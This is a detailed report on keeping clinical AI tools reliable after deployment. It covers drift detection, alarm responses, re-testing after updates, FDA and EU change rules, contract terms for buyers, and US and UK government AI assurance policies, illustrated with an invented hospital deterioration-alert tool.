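The most detailed recent study, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), followed four AI systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. It included only systems whose models, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same. One of them closely resembles the invented tool, because it predicts which ward patients will need intensive care within 24 hours.

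The table shows discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme.

| System | Discrimination: before use | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope: before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
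| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse, and for the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration worsened well before discrimination did. If its calibration figures are interpreted in the usual way, the deterioration system would later have shown a 2% risk for patients whose real risk was about 4%, and a 50% risk for those whose real risk was about 41%. A hospital that tracked only discrimination would have noticed little in the first six months.

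Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. Kopanitsa found that these signals changed before or alongside performance. A hospital can measure them immediately, whereas outcomes took one to three days to appear for the deterioration system and two to eight weeks for the diagnostic one. Checking for missing data takes little effort and is worth doing, even though the association does not prove that missing data caused the decline.

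The study covered one organisation and excluded systems that staff frequently retrained or adjusted, so it cannot show how often drift occurs elsewhere. Other results are milder. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in discrimination for a model that predicts death after surgery, although its patients differed from those in the original study. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and found little or no decline in performance in later half-year periods. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the veterans' algorithm between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic.

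The choice of measure also affects whether anyone notices drift. The veterans' algorithm's overall accuracy and discrimination stayed stable while more of its flags became wrong. About 97% of veterans did not go into hospital or die in the 90 days, so the accuracy figure mostly reflected correct results for healthy people.

Routine monitoring detected only one of these cases, Clalit's shift, which probably did little harm. Researchers found the surgical model's decline in a prospective study and the others by analysing past records. These cases are good evidence that monitoring could have detected some of the declines, but weak evidence that hospitals' existing monitoring detects them.

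### The problem with rare failures

The rarer the failures, the longer the control chart takes to raise an alarm. The table shows how long the chart would have to run for the same 96% chance of detecting a tripling of the failure rate.

| Original failure rate | Deteriorations needed | Hospital group | One hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 820 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,200 | 10 months | 8 years |
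| 1 in 10,000 | 82,000 | 8 years | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.2 million | 820 years | 8,200 years |

In every row, about 25 failures occur before the end of the period, compared with the usual eight. At the hospital, most missed deteriorations cause no serious harm, so 16 extra misses would lead to about one extra serious injury or death, even if staff also overlooked half of them. Waiting for this many failures would be unacceptable if each one destroyed an aircraft.

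Counting failures becomes less effective at detecting drift as the assurance level rises, even though drift matters most at high levels. At those levels, operators have to watch for earlier signs, such as missing inputs, near misses and errors that staff catch in time. These occur more often than accidents, but a change in their frequency does not measure the accident rate. Operators should also treat a single severe failure as an alarm. Hospitals that use the same version of a tool can detect drift sooner by pooling their records, though a pooled figure could hide drift at one of them.

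### What an alarm should set off

An alarm is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond to it. Hodge and colleagues call for a plan that defines the immediate action, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to fix the problem. The Smith Institute's article on assurance in live operation, *Trustworthy AI series, part three*, recommends setting thresholds for investigation, retraining or temporary suspension according to how much risk the organisation will accept.

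Arshadizadeh and colleagues give their simulated convoy six safety states. The vehicles drive normally in the safest state and more cautiously after a minor deviation. They slow down or brake hard when the risk is high, and switch to a simpler driving mode if the sign reader becomes unreliable. A hospital could grade its responses in a similar way, according to the worst credible harm:

| Worst credible harm | After the first alarm | If drift exceeds the limit |
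|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or overtime | Investigate within a month | Correct the tool at the next update |
| A longer stay or minor injury | Investigate within a week | Restrict the tool to patients for whom the evidence still holds |
| Serious injury or death | Add independent checks immediately and investigate the same day | Restrict the tool, or suspend it if the alternative is safer |

Because an investigation costs much less than a suspension, it can have a lower threshold. If the hospital group investigated at 13 misses a month instead of 17, it would have a false alarm about every 14 months, but it would detect the rise from 1% to 1.5% in about two months on average instead of more than eight.

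Suspension is not always the safest response, even at the highest level. If the tool misses 3% of deteriorations and staff overlook half of those, 150 patients a year go unnoticed and about 15 suffer serious harm. This exceeds the target of 10 but is far below the roughly 200 cases a year before the group had the tool. If staff have since lost the habit of checking patients themselves, switching it off could harm more than 200 a year. The group should instead add nursing rounds for the patients the tool now misses, and use its estimates only where they are still accurate. Suspending Pai's sign detector is much easier to justify because pilots already watch for the signs.

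The longer-term repair depends on the cause of the drift. Kolla and colleagues suggest adjusting the model's outputs after small, frequent shifts and retraining it after large, lasting ones. Neither would help if the problem were a broken data feed or nurses who had stopped responding to alerts.

Someone must also have the authority to act. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that each tool have an owner and "stop rules". At the invented hospital, the owner has to be reachable at night, and ward staff need to practise working without the tool before they have to.

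## Re-verifying after an update

Fixing a tool that has drifted usually means updating it, and the update can introduce new errors. Makers also update tools for other reasons, such as adding a data source or cutting running costs. For each update, somebody has to decide which old test results still apply and which tests to repeat.

### How conventional standards handle a change

For conventional software, engineers begin with a change impact analysis. They trace the changed code to the requirements it implements, the parts of the program that depend on it and the tests that cover them. They then do regression testing, repeating earlier tests to check that the change has not broken something that used to work.

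Suppose a programmer changes a handwritten rule to send an alert when a patient's oxygen saturation falls below 92% instead of 90%. The rule's output can change only for readings between those two values, so testers can concentrate on them.

IEC 61508 highly recommends an impact analysis after an update at every safety integrity level (SIL). It makes no recommendation about revalidating the complete system at SIL 1, but recommends it at SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SILs 3 and 4.

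Retraining a model adjusts many of its weights (its internal numbers) together, with no boundary between affected and unaffected parts. An impact analysis would therefore correctly conclude that any output may change, which does not help testers choose which tests to repeat.

Aviation has not solved this problem either. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes the practical guidance for AI in service as vague or dependent on developers' and operators' own processes.

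### A procedure for AI tools

Impact analysis still helps decide what kind of change has occurred, because some updates affect much less than others. The table applies it to the hospital tool, including the language model that might write a summary for each alert. A base model is the general-purpose model that a maker builds a product on.

| Change | What may differ | Earlier evidence that still applies | New tests |
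|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Alerts for patients with scores between the old and new thresholds | All tests of the scores | Recount misses and false alerts from stored scores, and check how staff respond |
| New data source | Scores that use the affected measurement | Results for patients without that measurement | Compare old and new readings, then test the affected patients |
| Altered instructions to the language model | Any summary | Tests of the risk scores | Repeat the summary tests, with several runs of the most dangerous cases |
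| Retrained weights | Any score | The hazard assessment and tests of the surrounding software | Run both versions on the same patients, and check each patient group |
| New base model | Any summary, including new kinds of error | Tests of the risk scores | Review the list of possible errors, then verify the summaries from the beginning |

A lower threshold cannot cause the tool to miss a patient it used to flag. It can still do harm through additional false alerts.

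After testing, the hospital group can release the new version in stages. It could first run the version in the background, without showing staff its alerts, and then use it at one hospital before the rest. A hospital with a tenth of the group's patients sees about 82 deteriorations in 30 days. If the new version missed 10% of them, an alarm set at four misses would have a 96% chance of going off in that time. If it missed 0.8%, the chance of a false alarm would be under 1%. A month at one hospital can therefore reveal a serious fault but not a small one.

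The group should also be able to reverse an update. This means keeping the old version ready to run, making sure that current data feeds still work with it, and deciding before the release what would trigger a return to it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend versioning the specifications so that they change along with the model, its training data and its conditions of use. Otherwise, a hospital could restore last year's model but test it against this year's requirements.

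### When a better version introduces new errors

Suppose the maker retrains the hospital tool, and the group runs both versions on the same 10,000 deteriorations. The old version misses 100 and the new one misses 80.

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches** | 9,850 | 50 |
| **Old version misses** | 70 | 30 |

The update lowers the miss rate from 1% to 0.8%, but the old version would have issued alerts for 50 of the 80 patients the new version misses.

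These new errors may be more dangerous than the old ones. Nurses may have learned which patients the old version tended to miss and checked them more often. If staff overlooked half of the old version's 100 misses a year, 50 patients went unnoticed. Suppose they still overlook half of the 30 patients that both versions miss, but 80% of the 50 new ones. Then 55 patients go unnoticed each year, so the new version does more harm even though it is more accurate. The update reduces harm only if staff overlook less than 70% of the new misses.

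The improvement can also be uneven. The old version missed 45 medical patients and 55 surgical ones. If the new version missed 15 medical patients and 65 surgical ones, it would miss fewer patients in total, but surgical patients would be worse off. It would have a higher overall miss rate than the old version at any hospital where surgical patients made up more than 25% of deteriorations.

During the changeover, the group could run both versions and send an alert if either flags a patient. Together they would miss only 30 deteriorations a year. They would also produce more false alerts, so this arrangement may not be suitable permanently.

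### Telling two versions apart

In a test of 600 deteriorations, the old version would miss about six patients and the new one about five. Chance can easily hide a one-patient difference. If testers used different patients for each version, the better version would appear worse about 30% of the time.

A paired comparison runs both versions on the same patients, so neither version gets easier patients by chance. The versions agree on 9,880 of the 10,000 deteriorations, so only the other 120 help to show which is better. But a sample of 600 deteriorations would contain only about seven disagreements, and the better version would still appear worse about a quarter of the time.

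Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good versions. With separate patients, they would need about 35,000 deteriorations for each version, or seven years of the group's patients in total. Pairing the patients would reduce this to about 23,500 deteriorations in total, or a little over two years. Even the full 10,000 would leave some doubt, because two equally good versions would differ by at least 20 misses about 8% of the time.

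The group could set a lower bar by requiring evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority, rather than proof that it is better. About 600 paired cases would usually be enough to show that the new version's miss rate is no more than one percentage point higher. Since the old version's miss rate is 1%, this would support the hospital's 2% limit.

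Small declines allowed at each update can add up. If each new version may have a miss rate one percentage point higher than the last, ten updates could raise the rate from 1% to 11%. Testers should therefore compare every new version with the original as well as with the previous version.

Paired tests also identify the patients the new version has started to miss. A sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. Doctors can then read the patient's record and judge whether the error is isolated or a sign of a wider problem, such as the new version failing to use a laboratory result.

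Testing on records from the years when the old version was in service also biases the comparison, because those records leave out many deteriorations that its alerts helped to prevent. Suppose treatment prevented half of the deteriorations the old version flagged. The records would include all 100 deteriorations it missed, but only about 25 of the 50 that the new version would newly miss. The old version would appear to miss 100 of 5,050 recorded deteriorations (2.0%) and the new one 55 (1.1%). This would greatly exaggerate the improvement and hide half of the new errors. Records from before the group had the tool avoid this bias, though they may no longer resemble its current patients.

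### How much the old version's record counts

A maker may argue that years of good service by the old version should count as evidence for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines this argument for a replacement that does the same job in the same environment, such as a new emergency shutdown system for a nuclear plant. Regulators already use similar reasoning. French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least equivalent overall, and the FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

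If an assessor knows the old system's failure rate, *p*, and has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse, the highest expected failure rate consistent with those beliefs is:

1 − *c* × (1 − *p*)

For the hospital tool, *p* is 1%. If the group is 90% confident that the update is no worse, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11%. The result is this high because the assessor's beliefs set no limit on how bad a worse version could be, so the formula allows for one that misses everybody. If the group is certain that the update is no worse, the result is 1%. Even then, the old record doesn't support claiming a lower miss rate than before.

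A few tests without a failure greatly reduce the worst-case estimate of the new system's failure rate. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The estimate is 11% before testing, about 0.5% after 10 tests without a failure, and about 0.1% after 1,000. Further successful tests never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not ruled out that both systems fail at exactly that rate.

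An assessor can go lower with more detailed knowledge of the old system, or with some confidence that it has no faults. A shutdown system that has never failed might justify that confidence, but the hospital tool cannot, because it misses about 100 patients a year.

The old system's record may not save much testing, even for very reliable systems. In another example, an assessor has a full estimate of the old system's reliability and is certain that the new one is no worse. The assessor then needs 100,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of 26 in a million, compared with about 175,000 in a standard calculation that ignores the old system. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the same 100,000 tests support a higher failure rate of 114 in a million, for which the standard calculation needs only about 40,000. These comparisons are approximate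 because the two methods support slightly different claims.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's estimated reliability as the starting estimate for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Tests quickly rule out a very bad system, but if the replacement has improved it to a mediocre one, it is more likely to pass. With the figures from one of their examples, this approach gives an expected rate of about 9 failures per million uses after 100,000 successful tests, while the cautious estimate is 26.

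These results assume that the tests are independent, represent real use and produce no failures. A fair test of the hospital tool would include some misses, so the exact figures do not apply to it, but confidence that an update is no worse still requires evidence. A maker's intention to improve a retrained model is weak evidence when any output may have changed, and a paired test provides much stronger evidence.

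The record from before the update becomes more useful once early tests have set an upper limit on the new version's miss rate. If those tests have ruled out a miss rate above 5%, and the group is 90% confident that the new version misses no more than 1%, the expected miss rate is at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%.

### Predetermined change plans in the United States

Medical device regulation was not designed for frequent updates. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally needs another review before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

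In December 2022, Congress created an alternative. A maker can submit a predetermined change plan with its device and, if the FDA authorises both, release the planned changes without a new application. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also explains whether the change will happen automatically and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
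- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It includes the results the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The maker must keep the test data separate from its training data. The FDA also asks a maker that reuses test data how it will avoid learning too much about them. If a maker tries many bad versions on the same test data, there is a greater chance that one will pass by luck.

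The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If a version fails its test, the maker must record the failure and can release the version only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan and the version passes a repeat test. The agency also asks whether makers have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

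One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the hospital tool. Intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping the share of events it detects within a fixed margin of the original. If tests show that the new version does this, the maker can release it. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan included no way to test it.

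A predetermined change control plan cannot change a device's intended use, and it can rarely change the patients or conditions for which the FDA authorised the device. Each change in the plan must be specific enough to test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to learn autonomously or be replaced without restriction. The FDA will consider automatic updates within set limits, whereas EASA's proposal excludes safety-related models that keep learning in use.

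In another of the agency's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct. The change in method means the maker needs a new application, even though the retraining was planned. This rule is sensible, because a maker that could choose a new standard after seeing the results could make almost any version pass.

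Fibresolve is an AI system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its maker updated it under a plan that required the new version to meet the same statistical targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

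Few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. The study called this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the barriers. Many makers may prefer not to update their devices. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after its release, counts more than 1,500 machine-learning devices authorised in the United States by June 2026 and describes those on the market as generally locked. Locking a device avoids new errors from updates, but its performance can still drift.

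### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes to a high-risk AI system from reassessment if the maker defined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

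*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this advance definition must be. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law. A maker could therefore plan a retraining carefully and still be unsure whether the retrained tool needed a new assessment. The FDA's three-part plan is the most developed template available, but following it does not guarantee acceptance in Europe.

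A hospital can also become responsible for an update. Under the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital could take on these duties if it changed the tool's intended purpose by rewriting its instructions.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council gave final approval in June 2026 to a law that simplifies the Act. The law moves the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

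The second date would apply to the hospital tool, though medical device law already covers it. The simplification law also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where the law covering a product has similar ones, so the final rules for medical tools could still change. A tool on the market before the start date comes under the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives makers a reason to postpone useful updates.

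### Language models that the vendor changes

Many products rely on a language model that runs on a vendor's servers, so the vendor can change the model while the hospital's own software stays the same. Vendors commonly offer dated versions of a model alongside a general name that leads to the newest version. Customers can avoid unexpected changes by selecting a dated version, which is called pinning. A hospital that uses the general name may receive a new base model without having tested it.

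*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from about 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. Those models are now obsolete, but an otherwise harmless change in format can still break the software that receives a model's output.

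Pinning gives the hospital time to test a new version, but vendors eventually retire old ones. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If the hospital's alerts depended on such a model, the group would see about 1,640 deteriorations in those 60 days. That is enough for a test of 600 or 1,000 new cases but not for one of 2,000. After the retirement date, the hospital could not return to the old version.

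Even when a model's name is pinned, the vendor may change its servers or software, or change the model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes an inexpensive way to check for such changes. The user repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gives to the possible tokens. A shift in their averages can reveal even a very small amount of additional training. The method works only if the vendor shows these probabilities. It does not show whether the answers have become worse, so the hospital would need to repeat its own tests after detecting a change.

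Hosted models also fit poorly with predetermined change plans, because a device maker can plan to retrain its own model on more data but cannot describe in advance what a vendor's next model will do. The maker should therefore treat a new hosted model as a new base model, even if the vendor presents it as a minor improvement.

### What each level could require

Retraining a model may change any of its outputs, so the assurance level can determine how much testing to repeat. The table lists suggested requirements for the invented group, based on the worst credible harm.

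| Worst credible harm | Tests after retraining or a new base model | Time needed | Most releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or overtime | Repeat a fixed set of old cases | 1 day | No practical limit |
| A longer stay or minor injury | Compare both versions on 600 new deteriorations | 3 weeks | 16 |
| Serious injury or death | Full re-verification, with 2,000 new deteriorations and then a month at one hospital | 15 weeks | 3 |

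A fixed test set is quick to run and good at finding obvious faults, but it becomes less informative as the maker learns what is in it and as the hospital's patients change. New cases avoid both problems, but the hospital has to wait for them.

At the strictest level, a hospital could not fully test a tool that changed every month. It would have to skip most releases or ask the maker to combine them. Lower failure limits would take even longer to test. Even if the tool missed nobody, the group would need nearly four months of deteriorations to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 2 in 10,000, it would need 18 months, and the maker would probably have replaced the version by then.

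Delaying a modest improvement does little harm. If staff overlook half of all misses and the resulting delay in care seriously harms a tenth of those patients, an update that lowers the miss rate from 1% to 0.8% prevents about one case of serious harm a year. Waiting 15 weeks to install it would lead to about 0.3 additional cases on average. A bad update that raised the miss rate to 3% would cause 10 additional cases a year until somebody noticed.

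A long wait is harder to justify for an urgent repair. If the tool has drifted to 3% and the update would restore it to 1%, waiting 15 weeks would mean about three more missed cases. The group could release the repair after a shorter paired test, keep the additional nursing rounds, and complete the remaining tests while the new version is in use.

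## What buyers can require and check

The hospital group cannot spend 15 weeks testing a new version if the maker installs it overnight. Buyers depend on their contracts for the notice, records and access that testing requires. They have the most bargaining power before they sign, while makers are still competing for the sale.

### Before the tender

The group should start by writing down what the tool will do, who will use it and for which patients. One sentence may be enough, such as "The tool alerts ward staff to adults who may die or need intensive care within 12 hours." The worst credible harm here is death, so the group assigns the strictest level before it looks at any product. If managers later want to use the same scores to choose which patients can go home early, they have to assess that use separately, because staff could then send home a very ill patient who has a low score.

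*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office, sets similar rules for US federal agencies. Agencies must identify the foreseeable uses of an AI system before they invite bids, and judge whether any is "high-impact". Where practicable, they must also share this judgment with bidders, who can then work out how much evidence to prepare.

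The memorandum classes a use as high-impact if the output is the "primary basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's life or rights. A maker of decision-support software could argue that the professional's judgement is the primary basis. That argument is weak for the hospital tool, because a nurse who gets no alert may make no decision. A buyer can avoid the dispute by basing the assurance level only on the potential harm.

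The tender should then ask for evidence that matches the level. At the strictest level, the group could ask each bidder for:

- the number of deteriorations tested and missed in each patient group, for the exact version on offer
- the source of the test patients, and proof that none were in the training data
- a list of known hazards and the maker's controls for them
- a list of everything that the maker or its suppliers can change after delivery, including any language model that runs on another company's servers

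For a tool that only helps managers plan staffing, a short test and a record of known errors would be enough. Asking for the full set every time would raise prices and could drive away small makers without protecting any patients.

### Testing the bids on local patients

Vought requires agencies to test the products on offer as far as practicable. They must choose their own data for independent evaluations. The data should resemble the cases the system will handle, and the vendor should not have access to them.

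The hospital group can do this quickly because ten weeks of stored records contain about 2,000 deteriorations. The group could run each bidder's tool on the group's own computers, so the makers never see the test records, and reject any tool that misses more than 29 deteriorations. If the group has never used such a tool, its records are also free of the distortion that successful alerts cause.

Testing several products makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If five makers offered tools that missed 2% of deteriorations and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 23%. The group should therefore test the chosen tool on new patients before accepting delivery. If the group runs this test in the background on the wards, it can also find broken data feeds, which stored records may not reveal.

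A hospital with a tenth of the group's patients would need two years to see 2,000 deteriorations. Small hospitals could buy jointly and pool their test cases, though each would still have to check its own data feeds and mix of patients.

### Terms that make a level enforceable

An assurance level does little to bind the supplier after delivery unless the contract covers what happens when the tool or its performance changes. The table lists suggested terms for the hospital tool.

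| Term | What the contract could require | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The maker runs only the version that the group has tested, including any hosted language model | The test results still describe the software in use |
| Notice of updates | The maker gives 15 weeks' notice of a retrained model or new base model and describes the change | The group has time to repeat its tests |
| Access to logs and errors | The group receives every score and alert with its inputs and version number, plus errors found by other customers | Staff can investigate missed patients and learn from faults elsewhere |
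| Right to re-test | The group may test any version on hidden cases and share the results with other hospitals | The maker cannot be the only judge of its product |
| Drift thresholds | Thirteen misses in a month start an investigation, and 17 require a repair plan | Neither side has to negotiate during an emergency |
| Rollback | The maker keeps the previous version ready and restores it within an hour of a request | A bad update does harm for less time |
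| Incident reports | Each side tells the other within 24 hours about any fault that could contribute to serious harm | The group can protect patients before the cause is certain |

The notice period should apply even if the maker has a predetermined change plan. A hospital can still insist on its own test under such a plan.

False alarms are far more common at the drift threshold of 13 misses than at 17, so a financial penalty at 13 would often punish a maker whose tool had not changed. A penalty at 17 is fairer, provided the maker can avoid it by showing that the hospital caused the problem. A maker with money at stake may also dispute individual misses, so the contract needs to define a miss precisely.

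Vought requires federal agencies to include only some of these terms. Contracts must let an agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months, and vendors must provide the access and time this takes. Contracts must also describe the vendor's own testing, and cannot stop an agency from sharing the methods or results internally. Vought encourages agencies, but does not oblige them, to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor roll it back if it fails. He asks them only to consider requiring notice of new features.

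An agency could therefore follow the memorandum and still receive an update without warning. If the hospital group relied only on its evaluations every six months, an update that raised the miss rate from 1% to 3% could stay in use for almost six months and seriously harm about five more patients.

The contract should also name who may suspend the tool. At the hospital, this could be a senior clinician, with a deputy on call at night, neither of whom needs permission from the maker or the finance department. The maker should report any danger at once and let the hospital decide what to do. It should not be able to switch the tool off on its own, because nurses may have stopped checking the patients the tool covers.

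The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets a similar requirement for military and intelligence systems. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. For a hosted model, the limit on changes amounts to requiring a pinned version.

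### Why makers resist some terms

Makers have good commercial reasons to resist pinning. Each old version needs computers, staff and security fixes, and costs rise if every customer chooses a different one. A maker that uses another company's language model may also not be able to promise 15 weeks' notice, because its supplier may give only 60 days. The hospital could pay for longer support, or choose a product whose model the maker can store and run itself. It could also keep the language model out of the alerts, so that losing the model would remove only the written summaries.

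Logs can expose trade secrets, and error reports from other hospitals can contain patients' data. The group usually needs only the version number, a description of the fault and the type of patient affected, so the maker can remove the rest.

Makers may fear that a hospital will publish the results of an unfair test. The contract could give makers two weeks to comment before the hospital shares them, except in an emergency. Makers may also hesitate to report incidents if a report could be used against them in court. A clause saying that a report is not an admission of fault would reduce this fear, though it could not remove all legal risk.

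Drift thresholds are the hardest to negotiate because drift may come from changes in the hospital's own patients or staff. A maker cannot reasonably guarantee a 1% miss rate after the hospital opens a surgical centre, but it can guarantee separate rates for medical and surgical patients and promise to help investigate when either rises. Rollback to an earlier version is easier to promise, but only while that version works with the hospital's current data feeds.

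### Rules for civilian agencies and health services

M-25-21, a companion to Vought's memorandum, covers how US agencies use AI after buying it and sets minimum practices for high-impact systems. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must track any waivers they grant for systems that do not comply, report them to the budget office and disclose them publicly, so outsiders can see where an agency has accepted a system without the usual safeguards.

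These memoranda have a single category of high-impact AI, with no levels within it. A system that helps decide on a housing benefit and one that could contribute to a death may both belong in it. An agency can ask for more evidence for the second, but has to decide for itself how much more.

The National Health Service in England has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. Assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, but the rating does not determine a fixed set of tests.

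This approach has the advantage of requiring the hospital to assess the tool on its own wards, even if the maker has already assessed it in general. The hospital must also review safety incidents and repeat its risk assessment when the software changes. Drift could still go unnoticed, because a patient who deteriorates without an alert does not look like a software incident unless somebody checks the tool's records.

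JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, relies more on senior approval. Defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, and projects with greater ethical risk need agreement from more senior people. Risk therefore mainly determines who must approve a system, rather than what evidence that person should see, as an assurance level would. Under the directive, assurance should continue throughout a system's life, but project teams have to work out which tests this requires.

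### The Pentagon's rules

Vought's memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, so its requirement for hidden test data does not cover the uses where an error may do the most harm. Three other documents, written within seven months of each other, govern much of the AI in those systems.

The earliest, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), is part of the annual defence authorisation act and comes closest to a scheme of assurance levels. It creates a team from across the Department of Defense to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The team must set assessment levels according to the risk of each use, along with performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models. It can also accept assessments by other government agencies, which would avoid repeated work.

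The framework is not due until 1 June 2027, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A targeting tool with 400 users would not qualify, even though one wrong recommendation could kill many people. The number of users may indicate how widespread a failure would be, but it is a poor measure of how severe the failure would be.

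The second document is the AI strategy of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. It requires the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the newest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

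The strategy's metrics cover the speed of deployment, the use of AI systems and their effect on missions, but not error rates. The strategy also does not require the board to publish its waivers, although civilian agencies must publish theirs. It gives the Chief Digital and AI Office two jobs that can conflict. The office's head leads the assessment team under section 1533, while the office is judged under the strategy on how quickly it delivers new models.

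The strategy also directs officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The clause stops a vendor from limiting lawful military uses. One argument for it is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces operate. But a vendor's limits may also reflect what its model can do reliably. Without those limits, the buyer has to know which uses have adequate evidence. The contract could allow any lawful use and still require the vendor to declare which uses it has tested and where it knows the model fails.

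The strategy also requires contractors to document their systems well enough for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help. A buyer can then credibly threaten to change suppliers if a maker refuses to repair a fault, though each replacement model needs testing too.

The third document, NSPM-11, makes assurance one of its four aims. The White House gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, including methods for keeping high-security systems sound in use. It also ordered agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not identify the office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. The memorandum does name officials to write the test methods,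 but that task does not include checking that each buyer has used them.

According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and effectiveness of its AI systems, whether bought or built in-house. It directs the agencies to create risk-based testing standards for common uses.

| Rule | Sets levels | Demands re-verification | Names a responsible office |
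|---|---|---|---|
| Vought's memorandum and M-25-21 | One category, high-impact | Regular evaluation, but tests before each new version are only encouraged | Each agency |
| Department of War's strategy | No | No | Yes for speed, no for verification |
| White House's NSPM-11 | No | Government must approve material changes, but no test is specified | Only for writing methods |
| U.S. Congress's section 1533 | Yes, once the framework is ready | Yes, at intervals the framework will set | A joint team until the end of 2030, then a successor |
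| UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 | Levels of ethical risk, mainly for approval | Assurance continues through life | Responsible AI Senior Officers |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Ratings for each hazard, with no fixed tests | Yes, after software changes | Clinical safety officers |

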